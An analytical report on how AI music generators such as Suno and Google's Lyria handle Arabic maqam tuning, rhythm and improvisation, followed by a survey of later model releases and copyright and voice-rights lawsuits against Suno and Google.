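Suno and Lyria 3 generate audio, which isn't restricted to a semitone grid. At 44.1 kHz, one cycle of the half-flat E lasts about 138 samples and one cycle of E about 134, and a waveform can represent either. The models' compressed codes or latents must also preserve the difference, which is harder to guarantee if the codec was trained mostly on Western music. With an open codec, a researcher could test this by encoding and decoding a real oud recording and measuring the third before and after.

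A lack of suitable recordings is a more likely obstacle. *Music for All* (2025), a study of AI music and its training data, found that only 5.7% of the hours in existing music datasets came from non-Western genres, and Arabic music would be only part of that. The figure covers datasets known to researchers, so Suno's and Google's private collections could be more varied.

A model can fail to learn the name of a maqam even when its training data includes recordings in that maqam, if the captions don't name it. If every Arabic song in the training data were captioned "emotional Arabic song" and a third of them were in Rast, a user who asked for "maqam Rast" might get it only about one time in three, because no caption would have connected the term with a sound. *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2025) includes sample prompts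 from two generators' original training that mention "80s pop" and "E major key". A caption that described Rast as C major would be worse than no caption, because it would teach the model to connect Arabic instruments with the wrong notes.

Finally, recordings of pianos, guitars and synthesizers contain far more notes at 311 and 330 Hz than at 320 Hz, so a model trained mainly on them is likely to produce one of the common notes unless it has strong evidence for the rarer one. Many Arabic pop producers also use keyboards with Western tuning, so training on a large collection of recent hits would only partly correct this.

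### Tests on Arabic maqam and related traditions

In *MazzikaAI*, Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) measured quarter tones in Lyria RealTime, Google's music model for live performance, so the results don't transfer directly to Lyria 3. Their software follows a person playing a keyboard and continually rewrites a text prompt that tells Lyria RealTime how to accompany the player.

For the main test, the researchers replayed one recorded performance six times. In three runs, the prompt described maqam Bayati on D in detail, including its half-flat E and its resting notes, and gave an instruction to avoid Western major and minor. In the other three, the prompt specified a Western scale instead. Each set of three runs produced about 18 minutes of audio, which they divided into short frames to measure the melody's pitch.

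| | Bayati description | Western scale |
|---|---|---|
| Frames more than 35 cents from any piano note | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Frames around the second note of the scale | 650 | 1,530 |
| Share of those frames in the half-flat range | 59.4% | 24.1% |
| Runs in which D was the strongest note | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The prompt evidently affected the tuning, but the jump from 24.1% to 59.4% makes the effect look larger than it was. The half-flat range contained about 386 frames with the Bayati description and 369 without it. The description mainly removed E flats and E naturals. Slides and vibrato can also land between piano notes, which probably explains much of the 14.9% in the Western runs.

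Du and colleagues found no clear peak at the half-flat E in the sound as a whole. They conclude that the model bends towards the quarter tone but doesn't use it as a stable note of the scale. Even this modest effect is uncertain, because there were only three runs per condition and the runs differed greatly. They also didn't test a prompt that simply names the maqam, which is what most users would write.

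Their results still suggest that users could try spelling out the notes and the tonic in the prompt. Telling the model which instruments to leave out worked less well. The detection software reported a cello more often when the prompt banned it, although the software had no category for the oud and may have mistaken an oud for a cello.

The evidence on regional styles is broader but less precise for Suno. For *Bias beyond Borders* (2025), Solak, Grötschla and colleagues generated about 73,000 tracks with Suno v4, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. They based the prompts on profiles of real artists from 79 countries and measured how far the generated tracks were from real ones by artists from the same countries. On one of their measures, where lower is better, Suno's average distance was 10.2 for Northern America, 15.2 for Western Asia and 21.8 for Northern Africa, the worst of 13 regions.

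These regions include Turkey, Israel and Armenia as well as Arab countries, and Western Asia did only slightly worse than Australia and New Zealand, at 14.7. The measure may also miss what matters most in Arabic music. It relies on models that summarize how music sounds, and if a summary leaves out a 50-cent difference in pitch, C major and Rast would appear nearly identical. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) reports that models of this general kind do worse on Greek, Turkish and Indian music than on Western music.

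Alanbatnews' claim that Suno captures the spirit of popular Arabic styles is compatible with these results. In Solak and colleagues' study, regional styles with large global audiences, such as K-pop, scored close to mainstream genres, and contemporary Arabic pop may benefit in the same way. But when asked for opera or ghazal (here, a South Asian song form), Suno produced music closer to real pop than to real examples of either genre. A model with that tendency would do well when asked for Arabic pop and badly when asked for an old-fashioned song in the style of Umm Kulthum, a difference that testing only popular songs would not reveal.

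Musicians in Cairo find such tools useful. Osho-Williams reports in *Between Oud and Algorithm* (2026) that the composer Amr Mostafa used AI for part of a track released in December 2025. Mostafa said AI was "recycling music you've heard before, which makes it familiar". Familiarity may be a large part of what Alanbatnews calls spirit, and it is often an advantage in pop music.

### Adapting a model to a new tradition

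Developers can try to fix a gap in the training data by adding an adapter, a small set of new layers, and training only those layers on the missing music. *Music for All* tried this with Hindustani classical music from northern India and Turkish makam, with mixed results. In their follow-up, Mehta and colleagues compared several kinds of adapter for two open generators, the token model MusicGen and the diffusion model Mustango.

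The training data consisted of about 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of Turkish music, cut into 30-second clips with captions listing the mode, rhythm and instruments. The Turkish collection covered 100 makams, with an average of only about an hour and a half of music for each. Adapters with about 40 million parameters worked best overall. Smaller ones learned too little, and larger ones tended to damage the model's existing abilities. Adapters in MusicGen's middle layers often reduced the output to beeps or static.

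For Turkish music, the two listeners preferred a version of MusicGen and praised its handling of changes between modes. Mustango came closer to real Hindustani recordings on an automatic measure, but the listeners heard inaccurate pitches and misaligned notes. Alanbatnews considers "tonal accuracy" the key advantage of Lyria, which uses diffusion as Mustango does, but diffusion doesn't guarantee it. However, Mustango is a much older and smaller system, and its training relied on chord information that the new recordings lacked.

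The study provides little evidence that the adapted models had learned makam. Listeners judged overall quality on ten prompts per tradition, nobody measured the tuning, and the listening test did not include the original models. Training the preferred Turkish version took only 22 hours of computing on a graphics chip, so a company with good Arabic recordings could make many attempts.

Recordings from related traditions might supply some of the missing data. *CultureMERT* (2025) found that training a music-analysis model on Turkish makam helped it with Carnatic music from southern India, and vice versa. But a model trained on Turkish recordings to generate Arabic songs could learn the Turkish third of Rast, which is about 35 cents too high for Cairo.

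*An Open Research Dataset of the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music* (2025) is a better source of labels, since it tags the congress recordings by maqam, rhythm and form. The playback speed of old discs is often uncertain, but a constant speed error shifts every note by the same number of cents and leaves the intervals intact. The sound quality would make these recordings more useful for testing than for training.

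To test Suno and Lyria 3, researchers could request the same short melody in Rast many times and measure only the sustained notes, so that slides don't count as quarter tones. They would first need to find the tonic of each track, which may not be C. If the thirds cluster around the pitch that musicians in the requested region use, that would be good evidence of accurate tuning. The test should also include Nahawand, which has no quarter tones, to check whether the model adds them as decoration.

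### The "physics" of the oud and qanun

Alanbatnews says Lyria focuses on the physics of the instrument. Physical modelling is a real method of making sound, but it works differently from Lyria 3. The programmer starts with equations for a vibrating object, such as the formula for the pitch of an ideal string:

f = (1 / 2L) × √(T / μ)

Here *L* is the length of the string, *T* its tension and *μ* its mass per metre. On a 60 cm oud string tuned to middle C, the vibrating length is 50.5 cm for E flat, about 49 cm for the half-flat E and 47.6 cm for E. The oud has no frets, so the player can stop the string anywhere between E flat and E.

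The Karplus–Strong algorithm is a simple physical model of a plucked string that needs only a short loop of numbers. It fills the loop with 137 random values, which represent the pluck. It then repeatedly outputs the first value and puts the average of the first two at the end of the loop. The averaging removes high frequencies fastest, so the note starts bright and becomes duller as it fades, like a real string's. At a sample rate of 44.1 kHz, the pitch is 44,100 / 137.5, or about 321 Hz, which is within 3 cents of the half-flat E.

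A convincing oud needs a more detailed model, with paired strings, a plectrum and a wooden body that strengthens some frequencies. A qanun normally has three strings for each note, and tiny differences in their tuning make the sound shimmer. All of these are settings in a physical model. If the programmer doubles the string tension, the equations determine the new pitch, even if nobody has recorded such an instrument.

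Google's description of Lyria 3 mentions no equations for strings. A diffusion model trained on recordings learns what ouds usually sound like, including how their notes fade, and may reproduce this very accurately. But it has no known setting for string tension or length, and it has to approximate any instrument unlike those in its training data from similar sounds.

If Lyria guesses at the sound instead of simulating the strings, that matters to someone making a soundtrack only if the result sounds wrong. Alanbatnews could be wrong about the physics and still be right that the oud sounds realistic. Acoustic measurements would help settle the second point. A tester could check whether the high overtones fade as fast in generated notes as in real ones, and whether the paired strings produce a natural shimmer. A close match would show that Lyria imitates the oud well, but not that it calculates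 how a string moves.

Wael ElMahallawy, who teaches qanun and music technology at the American University in Cairo, told Osho-Williams about using AI for the backing tracks of a Ramadan mini-series and playing the lead qanun and piano parts in person. The article doesn't name the tool or explain the choice, so this is at most weak, indirect evidence about Lyria. It suggests that productions that can afford a player could use AI for the backing tracks and a musician for the lead parts.

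### Rhythm

Arabic rhythms, called iqa'at, are repeating patterns of low and high drum strokes, *dum* and *tak*. The common rhythm maqsum has eight counts, with a dash for each silent one: dum, tak, –, tak, dum, –, tak, –. Changing the first tak to a dum turns it into baladi, another popular rhythm, so a generator can keep perfect time and still play the wrong pattern. Longer rhythms are harder. Samai thaqil, for example, has ten counts, with strokes on the first, fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth.

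Lyria 3 can handle at least one uneven meter, since Amante's Gregorian chant stayed in 7/8, but that test didn't involve Arabic drum patterns. A good test of samai thaqil would check every stroke in a passage at least a minute long, because a model might start correctly and drift into an ordinary four-beat rhythm.

### Improvisation

A taqsim (plural taqasim) is an improvised solo that explores a maqam, often without a regular beat. The player might begin around the tonic, work up to the ghammaz, move to another maqam and return. Maqam World calls this melodic course the *sayr*. The 30-second Gemini tracks of February 2026 were too short for a full sayr.

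Alanbatnews attributes the generators' weak improvisation to statistical patterns. Abu Shumays' account of melodic words makes that explanation less convincing, because human players also build new melodies from phrases they have heard many times. A generator trained on enough taqasim could learn some of the same phrases. It might still join them badly, for example by moving to a new maqam without first settling on a note that both maqams share.

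The lack of live interaction is a better reason to doubt the generators. Ashraf Fouad, who teaches Arab music at the American University in Cairo, told Osho-Williams that performers of the qasida, a long sung poem, often changed its maqam and melody because the words and the "interaction on stage" mattered most. Suno and Lyria 3 return a finished recording, so they cannot respond to a singer who holds a line longer than expected.

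Du and colleagues' system does respond to a player. After a phrase ends, it prompts Lyria RealTime to generate new music, which typically begins about a quarter of a second after the key press that triggered it. Two expert musicians who tried the system complained that the accompaniment kept its own tempo instead of following theirs. The software doesn't track the player's beat, and Lyria RealTime can't change tempo without restarting, so a better-designed system might follow players more closely. For now, the musicians' complaint supports Alanbatnews' judgement more directly than the outlet's own argument about statistics does.

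A blind test with oud players, like the one for instrument sound, could use taqasim of three minutes or more in a named maqam. The players would write down the maqam, each modulation and the final resting note, then judge whether the sequence of modulations made sense. Several takes from the same prompt would show whether the model can vary that sequence. The testers should also search for close copies of existing recordings. If the players could follow the modulations and couldn't reliably tell the generated solos from human ones, Alanbatnews' claim would be hard to defend for recorded music.

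## Lyria 3 among rival music generators

Anyone running such tests in December 2026 would be testing different models from those Al Jazeera compared. Google has released two successors to Lyria 3, and Suno has replaced everything it offered in February.

| Date | Google | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | | v5 |
| 18 February 2026 | Lyria 3 in Gemini, 30 seconds | |
| Late March 2026 | Lyria 3 Pro, up to 3 minutes | v5.5 |
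| 29 July 2026 | Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music | |
| 4 September 2026 | Lyria 3.5 in Gemini and the API | |
| 9 September 2026 | | v6, v6-wild and v6-mini |

### Google's longer songs

Alanbatnews expected Lyria to offer complete songs through an API, and it did in March, when Lyria 3 Pro raised the limit from about 30 seconds to three minutes. 李 reports in *谷歌AI音乐再升级！* ("Google's AI music upgraded again") that users could also specify an intro, verses, choruses and a bridge. Testers could then compare Lyria's song structure with Suno's instead of automatically rating Suno higher.

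Lyria 3.5 did not raise the length limit. *谷歌发布Lyria 3.5 AI音乐生成模型 聚焦人声与创作控制* ("Google releases Lyria 3.5"; 易, 2026) says its tracks run from 30 seconds to three minutes. The bigger change was in Google Flow Music, the company's site for making and editing songs. Users there can rewrite or translate the lyrics, swap instruments, change the beat, and adjust the vocals, drums and bass separately. This removes much of Suno's advantage in editing, since in February a Gemini user who disliked one line had to regenerate the whole clip. Google includes Flow Music in its AI subscriptions, with a different tier for each plan.

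Gemini users got the new model on 4 September. *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (McNeal, 2026) reported that they could now choose between short and long tracks and between vocal and instrumental music. Developers got finer control and, according to Constantin, can include up to ten images in their prompts, as well as timestamps for when instruments enter.

Instead of following Alanbatnews' faulty "Add Section" advice, a developer could use timestamps to ask in one prompt for an oud solo until 0:30 and other instruments after that. Someone would have to check that Lyria kept to the timing. Lyria handles each request separately, so the developer can't correct the result with a second prompt.

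Google's claims of better pronunciation and more emotional singing are harder to assess. 李 notes that Google published no new benchmark scores with the release. According to Küstür's (2026) *Google Lyria 3.5 ile yapay zeka şarkıları daha gerçekçi ses çıkarıyor* ("AI songs sound more realistic with Google Lyria 3.5"), the model card compares Lyria 3.5 with Lyria 2. Google had already reported that Lyria 3 was better than Lyria 2, so the comparison doesn't show progress since February. For now, Arabic speakers have only Google's description as evidence that the singing has improved.

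### Suno's new models

Suno v6, the current version in December 2026, comes in three models. Shulman describes v6 as precise and v6-wild as less predictable. Both are available only to subscribers. Everyone else gets v6-mini, which is faster and more efficient. So anyone comparing Suno with Lyria without a Suno subscription still doesn't hear Suno's main model. Suno says v6-mini gives better results than any other free music model, but gives no test results to support this.

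For Arabic lyrics, the most useful addition is probably the ability to change one word or line and keep the rest of the song. If v6 sang *kalbī* ("my dog") instead of *qalbī* ("my heart"), the user could redo that line. But Shulman's example replaces one English word with another, which is a different task from correcting the pronunciation of the same word. The user might have to add diacritics or respell the word to fix the pronunciation.

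Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company would retire its earlier models on the day v6 came out, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). This makes Al Jazeera's comparison impossible to repeat. Google still listed the 30-second Lyria 3 Clip for developers in September, but testers would no longer have Suno's v5 or v4.5-all.

The new models may also have learned from less Arabic music. Brody said Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data, combining music licensed from its partners with data from its users. Axios reports that the licensed music came from Warner, and that Suno was only then adding songs from BMG and from artists who release music through Believe or TuneCore. Suno's 2024 statement to a US court about its training data described older models. Even if Alanbatnews was right in February that Suno had a large store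 of Arabic songs, that may not be true of v6.

It is not known how much Arabic music v6 was trained on. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, notes that Suno disclosed neither which catalogs it used nor how much music. Brody said Warner chose which recordings to hand over. Warner invested in Rotana, a leading Arabic record label, in 2021, but this doesn't show that Suno received any of Rotana's songs.

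Brody argued that much of the improvement came from engineering and from tuning the models on users' preferences, not from the training music. That may well be true of sound quality, but it is less convincing for unfamiliar styles, because users can only prefer something the model already produces. If v6 sang the third note of maqam Rast correctly in 1% of its attempts, a listener would have a correct version to choose only about 2% of the time, because Suno makes two versions for each request. A listener who didn't know the maqam might still choose the other one.

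Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data consisted of these preferences and did not include users' uploaded audio. Its terms of service allow much more, giving Suno a perpetual, irrevocable license to use whatever users submit, including to improve its models. A poet who enters an unpublished Arabic poem keeps the rights to it but can't later withdraw Suno's permission to use it.

### Udio, MiniMax and HeartMuLa

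Udio would once have been an obvious third system to include, since its users can build a song section by section. But it now follows what the industry calls a "walled garden" model, in which users can't download their songs or distribute them elsewhere, according to Music Business Worldwide. Suno has refused to adopt this model, although it limits how many songs subscribers can download each month.

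Models from MiniMax, a Chinese company, may suit someone who mainly wants to understand every word. They generally sang the lyrics more accurately than Suno's in tests by HeartMuLa's developers and by Lei and colleagues, though Suno's vocals sounded better. These rankings could easily change in Arabic.

HeartMuLa is open, so researchers can run it on their own computers. Its six-minute limit is twice Lyria 3.5's. Shulman's announcement gives no limit for Suno v6.

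For research on Arabic singing, an open model has two advantages that matter more than track length, and either could justify using a model that sounds slightly worse. No company can retire a copy that a researcher has already downloaded, so others can repeat the test later. Developers can also train the model further on Arabic recordings, as Mehta and colleagues did with Turkish music and MusicGen.

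### Rankings and the missing Arabic songs

Published tests provide much more evidence about Suno's singing than about Lyria's, but the studies that scored Suno's singing did not cover Arabic.

The Suno scores in these studies are also out of date. They are for v4.5 and v5, which Suno has retired, and v6 could score higher or lower, particularly since it was trained on different music.

Artificial Analysis' blind votes cover newer models from both companies, which makes that ranking the most relevant one to a buyer. Rankings of this kind usually convert votes into ratings. If systems A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

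P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

With a 50-point lead, A should win about 57% of the time. That is a real advantage, but a user who tried one song on each system would still often prefer B.

An overall rating can also hide how well a system performs in Arabic. Suppose two systems are equally good in every other language and one vote in 100 concerns an Arabic song. If one system won all the Arabic votes instead of losing them all, its overall win rate would rise by one percentage point, or about seven rating points. Small differences in English pop would easily hide that. Arabic speakers need a separate Arabic ranking, with enough votes to divide by dialect.

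### Which record companies have settled

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. The two start-ups have since settled with different companies. The table shows the status of the lawsuits in late 2026.

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing, in two cases | Settled in October 2025 and licensed its music |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 and licensed its music | Licensed its music |
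| Sony | Suing, in two cases | Suing, in two cases |
| Other licensors | BMG, Believe | Merlin, Kobalt |

Sony was the only major company that had settled with neither Suno nor Udio as of February, according to WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station. Sony sued Udio a second time in July, over another 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. The Batch mistakenly reported that Suno had stopped generating music from scratch after a settlement. It may have confused Suno with Udio, which agreed with Universal to rebuild its system.

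In its answer of 1 September, Suno admitted getting training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a program for downloading videos. The dispute is about whether this was legal. Suno relies on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a license, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market.

The first case concerns 560 recordings, but PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the new complaint of 18 September lists 60,202 more. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, so the theoretical maximum is about $84 million in the first case and $9 billion in the second. The second figure is well above Suno's June valuation of $5.4 billion. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, the second case would cost Suno about $45 million. The totals would fall if the court counted all the songs on an album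 as one work.

On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until the first one settles whether fair use applies. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case. Suno says that case may also settle whether the labels can rely on "market dilution", the theory that a large volume of AI music harms human musicians even if no AI song copies any of theirs.

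Universal and Sony also object to v6, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno says v6's training data contained nothing from either company, but Brody told Axios that Suno had used technical and preference "learnings" from its earlier models. If those preferences came from listeners choosing between songs by a model trained on unlicensed recordings, the recordings may have had some influence on v6. Whether that would infringe copyright is much less clear than whether copying the recordings did.

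Round Hill, a music publisher, also sued Suno in August for damages that it says could reach $1 billion or more, and collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have brought their own cases. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that the owners of rights to songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem sued in November.

### Singers' names and voices

A license for a recording does not necessarily cover the singer's identity. Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno on 1 September, and 16 more, including The Chicks, joined on 24 November. Houghton (2026) explains in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that they accuse Suno of exploiting their names and voices, not of infringing copyright. They allege that v6 still accepts their names in prompts. The prompt "Willie Colón" allegedly produced trombone salsa with the late bandleader's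 name in the lyrics.

Suno replies that it converts artists' names into general descriptions of musical style. If so, users get more control over that process by following Alanbatnews' advice to describe a voice instead of naming a singer. The advice seems sensible whoever wins the case.

Houghton treats the judge's refusal to dismiss the case as a success for the artists. That probably overstates it, because the judge refused "in light of the new filing". Courts routinely deny a motion to dismiss when a new complaint replaces the one it challenged, and Suno can make its arguments again.

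### The Munich ruling

GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued Suno over six well-known compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favor on 31 July 2026.

*KI-Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, describes GEMA's evidence in its account of the 137-page judgment. GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and the musical style, but no instructions about the melody, and Suno generated recordings that closely resembled the originals. This took between four and 176 prompts per song. The court concluded that Suno v3.5 and v4 had memorized the songs, and held Suno responsible for the results because such simple prompts did not determine the melody.

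The court also applied US law to the training in the United States and found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno, mainly because the outputs were so close to the originals. A generator that never reproduced its training songs might do better under the same reasoning. The court declared Suno liable for damages and ordered it to disclose how it had used the songs since July 2023. The judgment was not yet final when SKW Schwarz wrote about it on 13 August, so a higher court could still change the result.

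GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says the Munich court confirmed that AI companies need GEMA's licenses even under US law. But the Munich court's interpretation of US law does not bind a judge in Boston. The two courts could easily disagree about the "rolling cipher", YouTube's technical barrier to downloading. The Munich court treated bypassing it as a violation of US law, while Suno still disputes in Boston that the cipher is the kind of protection the law covers.

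This case is also relevant to testing whether a model has memorized Arabic songs by entering their lyrics. If a model reproduces a certain melody in one attempt out of 176, ten attempts would miss it about 94% of the time, and a tester would need more than 500 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Several new melodies in a row are therefore poor evidence that a famous song was absent from the training data.

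### What Google may have trained Lyria on

Google faces a similar dispute. A group of independent musicians sued the company on 6 March, accusing it of training Lyria 3 on recordings taken from YouTube without permission or payment, as Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google* reports. The group had already sued three other AI developers.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026), the musicians' complaint alleges that Google used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of their music. Those hours equal 32 years of continuous sound, so they can't all come from the people named in the case. Both numbers also appear in Google's older research, which used 280,000 hours of music to train MusicLM in 2023 and 44 million recordings to train MuLan, a related model from 2022. The musicians may have assumed that Lyria 3 used the same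 collections, which is possible but not established.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. Shopifreaks' *Independent musicians sue Google* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge, gives two of its arguments: that the musicians can't prove Google used their particular songs, and that YouTube's terms of service would have given it a license anyway. Google has acknowledged training Gemini and Veo, its video generator, on YouTube uploads, but it won't confirm whether it did the same with Lyria.

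The musicians reply that the terms allow Google to host and distribute their songs, not to copy them into a training collection, according to Intelligibberish's *Indie Musicians Sue Google Over Lyria 3*. Google's argument is also weaker for older Arabic music, because a fan who uploads an Umm Kulthum concert usually doesn't own the recording and so can't license it. Even if the court accepts Google's reading of the terms, the license may cover only songs uploaded by their owners.

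Google says it trained Lyria on music that it and YouTube "have the right to use" under terms of service, partner agreements and applicable law. "Partner agreements" suggests that record companies licensed the music, while "terms of service" suggests ordinary uploads, and "applicable law" could include fair use without any license. Reporting that nobody knows whether the training music was licensed is safer than reporting that it was, because Lyria 3's model card doesn't say where the audio came from.

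Suno and Google may have trained their models on many of the same recordings, but only Google has a contract with everyone who uploads to YouTube. That could make a large legal difference.

### Whether SynthID makes Lyria safer

Alanbatnews recommended Lyria as the safer choice for professionals because of its SynthID watermark. But the watermark shows only a track's origin, not whether Google had permission to use the recordings it trained Lyria on.

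The watermark may even hurt a composer who uses Lyria. US copyright covers only the parts of a work that a human created, so proof that a model generated the melody weakens a claim to own it. Distributors may also refuse music once they know AI made it. In April 2026, the distributor Believe blocked songs made with Suno, though it later became Suno's partner.

Google's advantage in watermarking has also shrunk since February. Suno has committed to watermarking its songs, and Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, which relays New York Times reporting, lists watermarks among the safeguards Suno has already introduced.

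Filters address the risk of copying more directly. Constantin notes that Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. If the lyrics filter worked reliably, it would have stopped the prompts GEMA used against Suno. But it wouldn't remove melodies the model had memorized, so a user who entered original lyrics could in principle still get somebody else's tune. The Munich court treated memorization itself as an infringement.

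Suno's licenses don't guarantee legal safety either. Under its terms, Suno transfers its rights in a song to the paying subscriber who made it, but doesn't promise that any copyright exists. It also warns that other rights holders may be able to collect revenue when a song appears on other platforms. Warner's agreement gives its artists control over the use of their voices and compositions, according to Engadget's *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno*, but Warner can't give permission on behalf of Universal or Sony.

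Suno has named companies that licensed music for v6, whereas Google names no record company in its explanation for Lyria. On the evidence available in December 2026, Suno's claim to have trained on licensed music is therefore better documented, although two major labels dispute it and Suno faces far more lawsuits. A professional choosing between them would learn more by asking whether each company would pay the costs of a copyright claim than by checking for a watermark.
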